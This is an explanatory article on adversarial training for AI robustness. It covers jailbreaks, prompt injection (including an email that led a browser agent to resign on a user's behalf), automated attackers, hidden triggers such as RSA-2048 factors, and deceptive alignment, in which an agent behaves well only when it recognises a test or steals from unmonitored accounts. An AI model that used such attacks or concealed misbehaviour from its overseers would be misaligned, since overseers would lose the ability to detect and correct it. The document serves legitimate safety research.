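# Adversarial training for robust AI behaviour, and whether it is nearly adequate or cannot succeed

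## What adversarial training is and what is claimed for it

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine learning model more reliable. Developers search for inputs on which the model behaves badly, train it to behave well on them, and then search again, because the training may have introduced new weaknesses. The method was first used on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "stop sign" to a picture. Developers now also use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to try to stop them from giving dangerous help or taking harmful actions. Some researchers regard it as nearly adequate for robust behaviour and think more research will fix the remaining failures. Others think it cannot succeed, either because the search will always miss some failures or because training will teach a model to hide them.

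Adversarial training takes its name from the adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the term for an ordinary input with a small change, chosen to do the most damage, that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. The problem also occurs outside laboratories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists altered images that made self-driving vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, and stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed limit signs.

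### The loop

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the loop in a commercial product, a browser with an AI agent that reads pages and email, clicks, and types for the user. OpenAI trained a separate language model as an attacker using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. The attacker drafts a malicious text and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the text and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises its draft in this way several times before producing a final version.

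One attack from this process was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, prioritising attacks that currently work. By December 2025 it had shipped one such version to all users of the browser.

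The attack search, the step that looks for the input on which the current model behaves worst, can take very different forms. Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-line formula. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), a study from the safety group Redwood Research, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues paid contractors to write failing examples by hand. In either case the search has to be repeated as the model changes, because a model trained on a fixed collection of failures would learn to handle only those, and the next attacker would look for other failures.

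### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the loop as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W_{\theta}(x,y)\big],\qquad\text{where}\quad W_{\theta}(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The symbol $x$ is an input, such as an image given as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, chosen from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. So $W_{\theta}(x,y)$ is the worst loss that any allowed change can cause on one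 example. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst loss over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and "min" means choosing the parameters that make the average as small as possible.

Developers solve both halves approximately. For the inner half, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues changes every pixel once, by the full allowed amount in that direction. Projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues favoured, takes many smaller steps and pulls the input back into the allowed set after each one. For the outer half, developers run an ordinary training step on the changed input instead of the original.

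This formulation is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the worst loss on an example is small enough, no allowed change to that example fools the model, including changes nobody has thought of. But this holds only if the inner search has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around single images and kept arriving at similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. They did not rule out isolated, worse points that the search had missed. The guarantee also covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$ and does not extend to examples unlike those in $\mathcal{D}$. The objective takes the worst case around each example but averages across examples, which matters a good deal when the inputs are sentences.

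### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 input features. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, then gives one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Every weight has size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and a certain input scores 0.8. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1.

To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so a hundred of them lower it by 1, from 0.8 to -0.2. The label flips, although no feature has changed by more than 0.1. In general, the largest possible drop is the allowed change times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.1 × 10.

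A random change of the same size is almost harmless. If a coin toss decides whether each feature moves up or down, the hundred effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.1. To flip the label, more than 90 of the 100 tosses would have to move the score toward the wrong label, and the probability of that is less than two in a billion billion. Testing with random noise would therefore almost certainly miss a failure that an attacker who knows the weights can cause at the first attempt.

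If the classifier instead has five weights of size 0.5 and the rest are zero, the absolute weights add up to 2.5, and the same attacker can lower the score by at most 0.25. An input that scored 0.8 would still score at least 0.55 and keep its label. Training on worst-case inputs favours solutions of this kind. For logistic regression, the standard way of fitting a linear classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues derived that such training amounts to subtracting the largest possible drop from the model's margin of safety on every example, which penalises large total weight until the margins are large. However, the new classifier ignores 95 features and loses whatever information they held.

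The contrast between noise and attack carries over to neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and attacked it with their one-step method. The network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images without adversarial training and 17.9% with it. Two networks trained with random noise of the same size as the attack still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Their explanation, that neural networks fail because they are too close to linear, has held up less well than the method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity along the attack direction than along random ones. The example shows how small changes can add up, but it is not a full account of deep networks.

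### From pictures to language

For images, the correct answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the aim is different for language models, which should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. A dangerous prompt need not resemble any earlier one, so there is no obvious small set of allowed changes to search.

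The best-known failure of this sort is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are strings of near-gibberish that a computer has optimised against a particular model. Others are simple, and Hu and colleagues note that putting a harmful request into the past tense, or translating it, can be enough. In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as the resignation email above, and the user who suffers the consequences has asked for nothing improper.

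Hu and colleagues attribute the simple failures to the average in the objective. Developers want to minimise the expected worst loss over all the language a model might receive, but they can compute this average only over a finite training set. A model may withstand every small change to the prompts in that set and still fail on an ordinary sentence that is not close to any of them. The coverage gap is the difference between the failures that training examples represent and those that occur in use, and much of the later argument is about whether better sampling can close it.

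Language models also write their answers piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that safety training can therefore act mostly on the first few words. A model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe under ordinary evaluation, but this doesn't show whether it would stop partway through a harmful answer if an attacker got it past the opening.

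A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose, because it resembles a harmful one. To limit such side effects, Hu and colleagues add a term to the training objective that penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour on ordinary conversations. Any report that a defence blocks more attacks therefore also needs to include a measure of its effect on harmless use.

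### How to state and measure robustness

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without one, either no experiment could disprove the claim or a trivial one could. The attacker's knowledge alone makes a large difference. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and its defences and can compute gradients as in the worked example, while a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs.

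An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Suppose a company trains its chatbot on 500 published jailbreaks and then finds that all 500 fail. This shows that the chatbot has learned from its training data, but the value of the defence depends on whether an attacker who studies the retrained chatbot can write a new jailbreak that works.

The usual measure for language models is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or tasks on which an attack produces the forbidden behaviour. For classifiers, the corresponding measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the threat model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts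 as success, which harmful requests the testers sample, and the attacker's resources. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the judge, usually another language model, marks the answers correctly.

Two evaluators can report very different but accurate success rates for the same attack on the same model if they allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose an attack on a certain request works once in a hundred tries. An evaluator who allows one try will report 1%, while one who allows a hundred and counts any success will report about 63%, if the tries are independent.

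### Average and worst cases, and two different jobs

Developers usually assess a machine learning system by counting its mistakes on a held-out set of examples. Google DeepMind (2019) observed that this measures average-case performance, whereas robustness means acceptable performance even in the worst case. A worst-case standard suits systems that face attackers, who look for the worst case, and systems whose rare mistakes are very harmful.

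Ziegler and colleagues define a high-stakes setting as one with a measure of average performance on the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure that must not happen even once in deployment. In their illustration, people could examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training but not hundreds of millions in use. If a model failed catastrophically once in a million outputs, a check of 30,000 outputs would miss the problem 97 times out of 100, but the failure would occur about a hundred times in 100 million outputs. Adversarial training is supposed to help by deliberately searching for such failures.

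People expect adversarial training to do two jobs, which they often discuss as though they were one. The first is to make the model resist outside attackers, such as someone who writes a jailbreak or plants an email. The second is to prevent the model's own harmful acts in unusual situations where nobody is trying to trick it. For example, an agent might keep a company's accounts honestly throughout training and then, on finding an account that nobody monitors, move money out of it. The problem in that case is the agent's own disposition, which the unmonitored account only gave it an occasion to act on.

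*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on this second job, gives two reasons why rewarding good behaviour in training may not be enough. The first is that such training gives only an average-case assurance, which no longer holds when the model is used in conditions that differ from those in training. The second is that a model capable of planning might come to pursue a different objective from the one training rewarded.

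The jobs differ in what developers can train on. Developers can learn from outside attacks after they happen, and OpenAI describes feeding attacks it observes in the wild back into its training loop. A model's own harmful acts may be too serious to allow even once, so developers have to invent the situations in advance and stage them realistically enough that the model responds as it would in a real one. A low success rate for jailbreaks is evidence that a model resists outsiders, but applying it to the accounting agent requires further assumptions.

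### Three claims

The most ambitious claim for adversarial training is that it is nearly adequate on its own. Mądry and colleagues came close to saying this in 2017, when they concluded from their image experiments that "secure neural networks are within reach". Hu and colleagues call the method one of the most promising for language models and attribute its failures to poor coverage, which they then try to fix. Ziegler and colleagues ran an experiment in which failures became harder to find but did not disappear, and they hoped that later work would make the method dependable enough for high-stakes use. None of the three groups said the work was finished, but all of them saw what remained as a familiar kind of research problem.

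A more modest claim is that adversarial training is useful as one layer among several. OpenAI combines it with monitoring, safety instructions in the material the model reads, and requests for the user's confirmation before consequential actions. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to make attacks more difficult and costly. On this view, a defence that regularly fails can still be worth having if the other layers catch enough of the attacks it misses.

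The opposing claim is that adversarial training cannot succeed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, raises the weaker possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average-case ability as systems improve. The full claim needs one of two stronger arguments. One is that there are so many possible inputs that any search will miss some failures. The other is that a model under repeated correction may learn to behave well on the inputs the search covers and keep behaving badly on others.

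These two arguments have different consequences for the layered view. If the search misses some failures, adversarial training still removes the others, and a company can sensibly keep it as one defence among several. But if training teaches the model to conceal problems, using it even as one layer has a drawback, because each round may leave a problem in place while removing the visible signs that monitors in the other layers rely on.

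## The case that adversarial training is nearly adequate

The argument starts from Mądry and colleagues' objective of minimising a model's worst-case loss. If that loss were negligible on every input the model could meet, and measured the right thing, there would be nothing left to fix. Supporters therefore see the goal as clear and think developers only have to get closer to it. They would attribute existing models' failures to an attack search too weak to find the worst input, gaps in the training examples, or a training target that rewarded the wrong behaviour.

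### Where failures come from

Hu and colleagues separate search from coverage. Let $W$ be the true worst loss on an example, as before, and let $\hat W$ be the worst loss that the developers' search actually finds. Developers see the average of $\hat W$ over their training set. They care about the average of $W$ over everything the model will meet in use, $\mathcal{D}$. The difference has two parts:

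$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[W]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\hat W]\;=\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[W]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[W]}_{\text{coverage}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[W-\hat W]}_{\text{search}}$$

The search part is never negative, because a search cannot exceed the maximum. Suppose the attack used in training succeeds on 2% of the training prompts, while a much stronger attack succeeds on 5% of the same prompts and on 20% of new prompts collected from users. Then about 3 points of the shortfall come from search and 15 from coverage, so the developers should spend money on new prompts before a better attack.

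The kind of prompt that causes a failure can also help identify the reason for it. Hu and colleagues call a prompt model-specific if it works against one model but is unlikely to draw a harmful answer from others, as is the case for most optimised strings of gibberish. A data-specific prompt, such as a dangerous request in the past tense, tends to work on many models because those models learned from similar text. A jailbreak that transfers widely therefore suggests that the training data covers too little. Hu and colleagues think coverage is poor because language is too varied for a small dataset and because robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning does.

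Neither term in the equation helps if the loss itself is wrong. Daniel Ziegler, who led Redwood's experiment, separates two difficulties in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The first is giving a good training signal for work that people cannot easily judge. Filan gives the example of a robot chief executive at Amazon. The company wants decisions that raise long-run profit, but it cannot tell which decisions those are. The second is getting a system to behave well every time, including when the stakes are high. Ziegler points out that solving the first leaves the second open, since a system could do perfectly in training under a perfect signal and still fail afterwards. Training can also have a poor target in smaller ways, such as rewarding only the opening words of a refusal or never penalising over-refusal.

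### Measuring and reducing each error

Developers can estimate the search error by running an attack that uses more compute on the same prompts and seeing how many more failures it finds. This gives only a lower bound, because a still better attack might find more. They can check coverage by leaving whole categories of prompt, such as translations, out of training and then testing on them. They can check the target by asking careful people to regrade a sample of the answers that an automatic judge accepted.

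Hu and colleagues go further on coverage with Distributional Adversarial Training, which uses a second language model to generate prompts likely to lead to given harmful answers. Suppose the loss never exceeds $M$ in size and the generated prompts differ from real ones by $\varepsilon$ on average, measured by the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of prompts. Then the average worst-case loss on generated prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the average on real prompts, so the estimate is tighter when the generator matches real prompts more closely.

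The bound is useful for common failures but much less useful for rare ones. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, then $M$ is 1, and a generator with an $\varepsilon$ of 1% puts the estimate within 2 percentage points of the truth. That would help a company trying to reduce a 20% failure rate. To estimate a rate of one in a million, $\varepsilon$ would have to be well below one in two million. Hu and colleagues assume a value of $\varepsilon$, which nobody can compute without the true distribution of prompts.

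The optimistic view also relies on attackers improving along with models. A company usually has its newest model before outsiders do and can use it to find failures, much as OpenAI does with its automated attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says the safety community had often assumed that robustness would arrive by itself as systems became more capable. Someone who believes in adversarial training can reject that assumption, as FAR.AI does, and still expect stronger models to help, provided developers use them as attackers.

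Redwood's staff were training a classifier, a model that marks text as safe or unsafe, and wanted an efficient way to find its mistakes. But in *Redwood Research's current project* (2021), Buck Shlegeris describes what he calls a no-free-lunch theorem: any method that finds the classifier's likely mistakes could also run during use to prevent them. If a second model detects dangers that the first misses, developers can use both. Running several checks on every output takes a lot of compute, so developers would still want to combine the checks' abilities in a single model that needs less. Shlegeris thought that if only this step remained, the core of the problem was probably solved.

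In adversarial training, every advance in finding a model's mistakes also strengthens its defence. But if the attacker is built from the same model as the defender and has the same information and time, training against it may not improve the defender. The attacker needs some advantage, such as more computation, human help or access to the defender's internal workings.

### Christiano's worst-case argument

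Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, made a more guarded case for optimism in 2018. He was hopeful only about preventing malign failures, in which a system remains competent but works toward a goal that nobody intended. In what he called benign failures, a system performs badly in a situation it cannot handle, perhaps to the advantage of an outside attacker. He thought eliminating these in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. Most jailbreaks are benign in this sense, however harmful their results, so his argument gives little reason to expect adversarial training to make chatbots immune to them.

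He also wanted an overseer considerably smarter than the model in training, who could recognise a malign failure by looking at an input and an output. He hoped to create this overseer through amplification, in which a person works with many copies of an AI model to answer questions that neither could answer alone. He suspected that other safety researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they had pictured an overseer less intelligent than the model.

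Even with such an overseer, Christiano did not expect a search over inputs to be enough. In his hypothetical example, finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, so the twentieth takes about 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. A search that runs a thousand times faster finds only ten more failures in the same time. The world is far more complicated than any training procedure, so a deployed system will fail in ways that the search did not reach.

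Most of Christiano's suggestions were therefore ways of making the adversary's job easier. Interpretability tools, which partly reveal how a model works inside, could show the adversary where to look. The adversary might also control part of the model's internal computation directly. Christiano saw that this control would need limits, because an adversary must be able to reproduce any failure that could arise naturally, but one with too much control could force a safe model into a catastrophe.

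He revised the argument in 2019, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* builds on his framework. In the relaxed version, an adversary that cannot construct an input may instead offer a "pseudo-input", which is a description of the situation. Redwood later gave a deliberately contrived example. Suppose a model will misbehave once it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain long enough to suggest that the year is 2030. An adversary might know this but be unable to compute the blockchain. It could still describe the situation, and developers could train the model not to misbehave there. For this to work, the descriptions have to cover every real failure, and a good model has to be able to behave acceptably on all of them, including those that match no possible input.

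Christiano wanted two other techniques alongside adversarial training. One was verification, a mathematical proof that no input produces the forbidden behaviour. He acknowledged that such proofs are very hard for large models and that nobody knows exactly what they should prove. The other was transparency, meaning understanding a model's reasoning well enough to predict when it would turn malign. He warned that repeated training against the failures people can understand might leave behind the ones they can't. Developers who found a potentially catastrophic failure through transparency would often do better to treat it as a near miss and rework the project than to train the failure away and continue.

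Christiano's 2018 argument is a case for not giving up. He thought that no one had found a convincing deal-breaker for any of the approaches, and that they might succeed together. He also thought worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that AI built with existing methods might prove impossible to align. ARC, the organisation he founded, has since described another way to pursue the same aim. Its researchers want to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe by analysing the model's mechanism, at least as accurately as they could by sampling its behaviour. They would then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. If that worked, developers would not need an adversary to produce each failure.

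### Redwood's proposal

In 2021, Redwood Research set out to try the approach on a small problem, at Christiano's suggestion. It aimed to ensure that a language model that continues snippets of fan fiction never described anyone getting injured. Injury stood in for something that a powerful future system must never do, such as deceiving its creators. The filtering also had to preserve the quality of the stories, so that people comparing a filtered continuation with an unfiltered one would prefer the filtered one about half the time.

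The staff planned first to train a classifier to estimate whether a person would call a continuation injurious, and to have the story model try again until the classifier accepted its output. They would then train a single model to behave like the two combined but use less computation. The classifier could reject many harmless sentences, as long as it never accepted a harmful one and the quality of the stories did not fall.

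*Redwood Research's current project* explicitly states its main assumption, that developers already have a slow but trustworthy way to tell whether the model has done the forbidden thing. For injuries, that could be a person reading the text. For a powerful future system, it might be a person looking for obviously terrible outputs, or an amplified process of deliberation. In the terms used above, Redwood assumed a good training target and worked on search and coverage.

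Deciding what counted as an injury was still difficult. In one snippet, priests aim deadly spells at a character, and the continuation reports only that "they were successful". Smaller language models continued the story as though the character were unharmed, so Shlegeris concluded that they had not understood the sentence. He did not count the snippet as a failure, because the project concerned harm that a system does knowingly. He was unsure about this choice, since a cautious system perhaps ought to reject whatever it doesn't understand. If a team can disagree about what counts as an injury in a story, agreeing on what counts as deception by an AI agent will be harder.

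In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, Christiano explained how the experiment fitted into the larger problem, and disclosed that he had proposed it and sat on Redwood's board. He saw two main sources of risk. An AI system might do something terrible that people could not recognise until too late, or it might behave well under human control and turn on people once they could no longer correct it. Adversarial training, which would run the system on many simulated opportunities for betrayal, was one of the main candidates for dealing with the second problem. But the simulations help only if people can recognise a betrayal, so the first problem has to be solved as well.

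Christiano wanted far higher reliability than machine learning researchers normally aim for, between ten and thirty nines. Ten nines allow one failure in ten billion. He wrote that developers would certainly want to know about a model's failures but, depending on the details, might prefer not to train on them because the model could overfit. He also thought developers would need more than large teams searching for failures before they could be confident in a model.

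Redwood originally aimed to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious continuation, according to its retrospective, *Takeaways From Our Robust Injury Classifier Project* (available as audio from BlueDot Impact). The staff presumed that reaching this goal would have required new robustness techniques. They did not reach it, and Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

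### The reply to broken defences

Attackers have repeatedly broken adversarially trained models. Proponents usually reply that most of those models trained on fixed or weak attacks, so the full method has not been tested. A new jailbreak that defeats a model trained once on a fixed collection of attacks is little evidence about a method that keeps searching for new ones.

Hu and colleagues make a version of this reply when they blame poor coverage, but their diagnosis supports only part of it. The methods they criticise use a fixed list of prompts, but they do search again during training for changes to each prompt's numerical representation. Those defences were therefore a fair test of the search but a poor test of coverage. The reply also risks becoming impossible to disprove. After any successful attack, a supporter can say that the search should have been stronger or the data broader,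 and this will always be trivially true, because a search that had included the attack would have found it.

### Who holds the view, and what would refute it

The researchers whose work supports this argument make weaker claims themselves. Hu and colleagues call adversarial training "one of the most promising methods", but it could be that and still be far from adequate. Ziegler and colleagues introduce it as "one technique" for high-stakes settings, and Christiano wanted several other methods alongside it. Mądry and colleagues came closest to claiming that it is nearly adequate, but they were writing about images. More recently, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers a training method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. It suggests that this might be sufficient where a small number of mistakes is acceptable, and that strong enough methods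 of finding contexts in which a system behaves badly might add robustness. This safety case would need a good attack search, but it does not assume that developers have one.

The strong claim is testable only if its supporters say in advance what a fair trial would be. A reasonable trial would repeat the search as the model changed, draw on a wide range of prompts, use a judge that careful people agree with, and report the effect on harmless requests. New attackers would then try to break the finished model. One successful jailbreak would not refute the claim that the method is nearly adequate. The results would count heavily against the claim if the new attackers' success rate stopped falling as developers spent more on search and data, or if it fell only because the model refused more harmless requests. For high-stakes uses, the claim would also fail if the remaining failures were too rare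 for any affordable search to find but common enough to occur in deployment.

This argument assumes that training on a failure removes it. Suppose developers find that an agent steals from unmonitored accounts and train on that case. Afterwards they find no theft in any test, but only because the agent has learned to recognise tests. Their search found the failure, their examples covered it, and their judge marked it correctly. If an experiment showed this happening under otherwise good training, it would refute the claim that every failure comes from search, coverage or target, and more work on those three would not be enough to fix the problem.

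## The case that adversarial training cannot succeed

Critics of adversarial training make four arguments. The first is that an agent would defeat the method if it passed tests because it had learned to recognise them. The second is that language allows more attacks than anyone can train against. The third is that developers cannot produce some of the inputs that matter. The fourth is that the models that score behaviour during training have weaknesses that the system being trained can learn to exploit.

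Answering one of these arguments does not answer the others, partly because they concern different threats. The number of possible attacks matters mainly when an outsider is looking for one. Inputs missing from training and tests the model can recognise matter most if the model has aims of its own, since ordinary errors are not timed to avoid detection. Scoring that can be exploited can spoil training even without an outside attacker or a hidden aim in the model.

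### More attacks than anyone can train against

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini estimates that a text model chooses among about 100,000 tokens and that a prompt might contain a thousand words. Counting each word as one token, there are 100,000 to the power of 1,000 possible prompts, a number with about 5,000 digits. Developers can train on only a tiny share of them before they release the model. An attacker can then study the released model for as long as they like and needs only one prompt that works. Critics conclude that developers will always miss at least one working prompt.

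The argument also needs the premise that training on attacks teaches a model something narrower than the rule its developers had in mind. The size of the space isn't enough by itself. A pocket calculator correctly adds pairs of numbers nobody has ever typed into it, because it follows the rule for addition.

Some evidence supports this premise. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automated attacker, RL-Hammer, wrote prompt injections against a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers then added these injections to the model's training data. Afterwards, similar attacks succeeded less often, but the model resisted other strategies no better than before. RL-Hammer had mostly reused two templates, so the injections varied little. Hu and colleagues would call this poor coverage, and training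 on more varied injections might have worked better.

Developers also struggle to tell an automated search what to look for. Carlini points out that nobody can write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Researchers often use a substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". A search using this substitute can miss a prompt that makes the model give the same instructions after a different opening.

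An attacker doesn't have to explore the whole space either. GCG, a well-known attack, uses gradients to write a 20-token addition to a prompt. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible additions, but GCG makes only 256,000 queries, in 500 steps of 512 each (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Developers can run the same attack on their own model before release, but they have to remove nearly every weakness because an attacker has to find only one.

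Suppose a model has 1,000 separate weaknesses, and each search has a 1% chance of finding any given one. An attacker who runs a single search will almost certainly find something. To cut the attacker's chance of success to about half, the developers have to leave no more than about 70 weaknesses. That takes roughly 270 searches, even if every fix works and causes no new problems. If the attacker runs more searches, the developers have to run more as well.

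The defender has to move first, which makes defence harder but doesn't show that it is impossible. The best counterargument comes from cryptography, where the defender also moves first. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but experts still consider its successor, adopted in 2001, secure in practice. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, but they would not call it secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours. Their own adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 defences they tested more than 90% of the time.

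Carlini concedes that text may be much easier to defend than images, because an attacker has far fewer possible inputs to choose from. He worries more about how to tell whether a defence works. He says he can check a defence for an image classifier in two days, but he doubts that anyone knows how to check one for a language model. If he is right, developers could build a defence that works and have no good way to show it.

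The argument from numbers therefore supports the claim that adversarial training is difficult. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) still calls adversarial examples a "foundational and unsolved problem", but the problem could be solved later. Showing that adversarial training cannot succeed would require a theorem, such as the one *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) offers for protective wrappers around a model, and the conclusion would depend on the theorem's assumptions.

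Carlini also thinks that resistance to attackers would reassure people who worry that a model will misbehave on its own. He reasons that if someone trying to make a model misbehave can't, it won't misbehave by chance either. But this holds only if the attacker can present the model with everything it might encounter later.

### Inputs that nobody can produce

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) uses an example of Christiano's in which a model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. A security company had published this 617-digit number as a challenge, and nobody publicly knew its factors when Hubinger wrote. The model can check for the factors with a single multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to produce them. Even an adversary who understood the model's entire program could not write down the input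 that makes it misbehave. If somebody later published the factors, the model might come across them on an ordinary web page.

Any condition that is much easier to check than to produce will serve as a trigger, as the long blockchain did in Redwood's example. A model could instead wait for thousands of mutually consistent news reports from a future year, which developers would find hard to fake. Hubinger also considers a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. Such a proof may not exist, unlike the factors of RSA-2048, so an adversary that has to show that a trigger is possible would fail even if it knew exactly what the model was waiting for.

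If a model has such a trigger, nobody can produce it during training, and it turns up in use, then no search over inputs can find the failure in time. More computing power helps only if it is enough to produce the trigger. But the argument applies only to searches over inputs, and it makes a strong assumption about the model. An ordinary flaw in a language model is unlikely to depend on the factors of one particular number. A model would have such a trigger only if it was trying to avoid detection or if somebody had planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The argument therefore has little bearing on everyday jailbreaks, and its weight depends on how likely training is to produce a model that hides its aims.

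The natural reply is to give up the requirement that the adversary produce the input.

### Training on descriptions of inputs

Relaxed adversarial training uses Christiano's pseudo-inputs, which only describe a situation. In Hubinger's version, people working with copies of the model act as both adversary and overseer. The adversary looks for a description of a situation in which the model would act unacceptably. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting do not count as unacceptable.

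The overseer then estimates how likely the model is to meet such a situation in use, and how likely it is to act unacceptably if it does. Training penalises the model by the product of the two estimates. Writing $\alpha$ for a description, Hubinger relies on this relation:

$$P(\text{unacceptable act})\;\geq\;\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable act}\mid\alpha)$$

The right-hand side can't exceed the true risk, and it equals the true risk when a single description covers every bad case. Hubinger uses it as an approximation. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 2% chance that the model will meet the factors of RSA-2048 and, after inspecting the model, is 90% sure that it would then misbehave. The penalty is 1.8%, even though nobody has produced the factors. Weighting by likelihood also keeps the adversary from winning with absurd descriptions. Any model would misbehave in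 "a situation that would make this model want to kill everyone", but for a good model the overseer should think there is almost no chance of that situation arising.

The scheme works only if the overseer's low estimates are right. The overseer must therefore predict what the model would do in situations where it cannot run the model. Every dangerous model must also have some description that would alarm the overseer, and the adversary must be able to find that description without too much effort. Hubinger thinks these conditions on the adversary are fairly manageable, because an overseer that starts out uncertain will trust a model only after understanding it. If the model is opaque, the adversary only has to name a danger that inspection has not ruled out.

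The same caution makes another condition much harder to meet. Training has to be able to find a model that is safe and can convince the overseer of it. If the overseer distrusts whatever it can't understand, and nobody can build a capable model that the overseer understands, the method will reject safe models along with unsafe ones. Hubinger considers this condition the most critical.

The overseer also runs on the model it is checking, so a model that deceives people might corrupt its own oversight. Hubinger proposes keeping people involved and using an older version of the model as overseer. If that overseer found a problem, developers would search saved versions for the point where the problem began and retrain from just before it. The method would only have to prevent training from producing a deceptive model, not reform one that was already deceiving its overseers.

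Hubinger's proposal depends on being able to understand a model by looking inside it, and he says it has little chance of working without good enough tools for this. He answers the claim that nobody can train against an input they can't produce, but his answer requires developers to read a model's dispositions from its internal workings, which may be just as hard.

Latent adversarial training, in which the search changes the model's internal activations, might avoid some of that reading. If a model contains a check for the factors that leads to a harmful plan, the adversary could try to trigger the plan directly. But the model's computation might be so tangled that no small change triggers the plan. The adversary might also activate a harmless ability, such as a good model's ability to predict what a hostile opponent would do, and training might then remove it.

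### Rewarding the ability to spot a test

The accounting agent could learn to recognise tests from a trivial cue. Suppose developers train it on 1,000 staged accounts, all created by a script that used round balances. An agent that has learned not to steal earns full reward, but so does one that has learned only not to steal from accounts with round balances. The rewards therefore don't favour the honest agent, and the developers see a perfect record either way. If they notice the round balances and vary them, they remove that cue, but the agent may find another.

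The agent in this example needs no plan to deceive anyone. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses a more worrying case called deceptive alignment. A model that had its own goal and understood what its training rewards would have a reason to behave well during training, because misbehaviour would lead training to change that goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) likewise argues that very capable systems trained much like existing ones could learn to act deceptively because doing so earns more reward.

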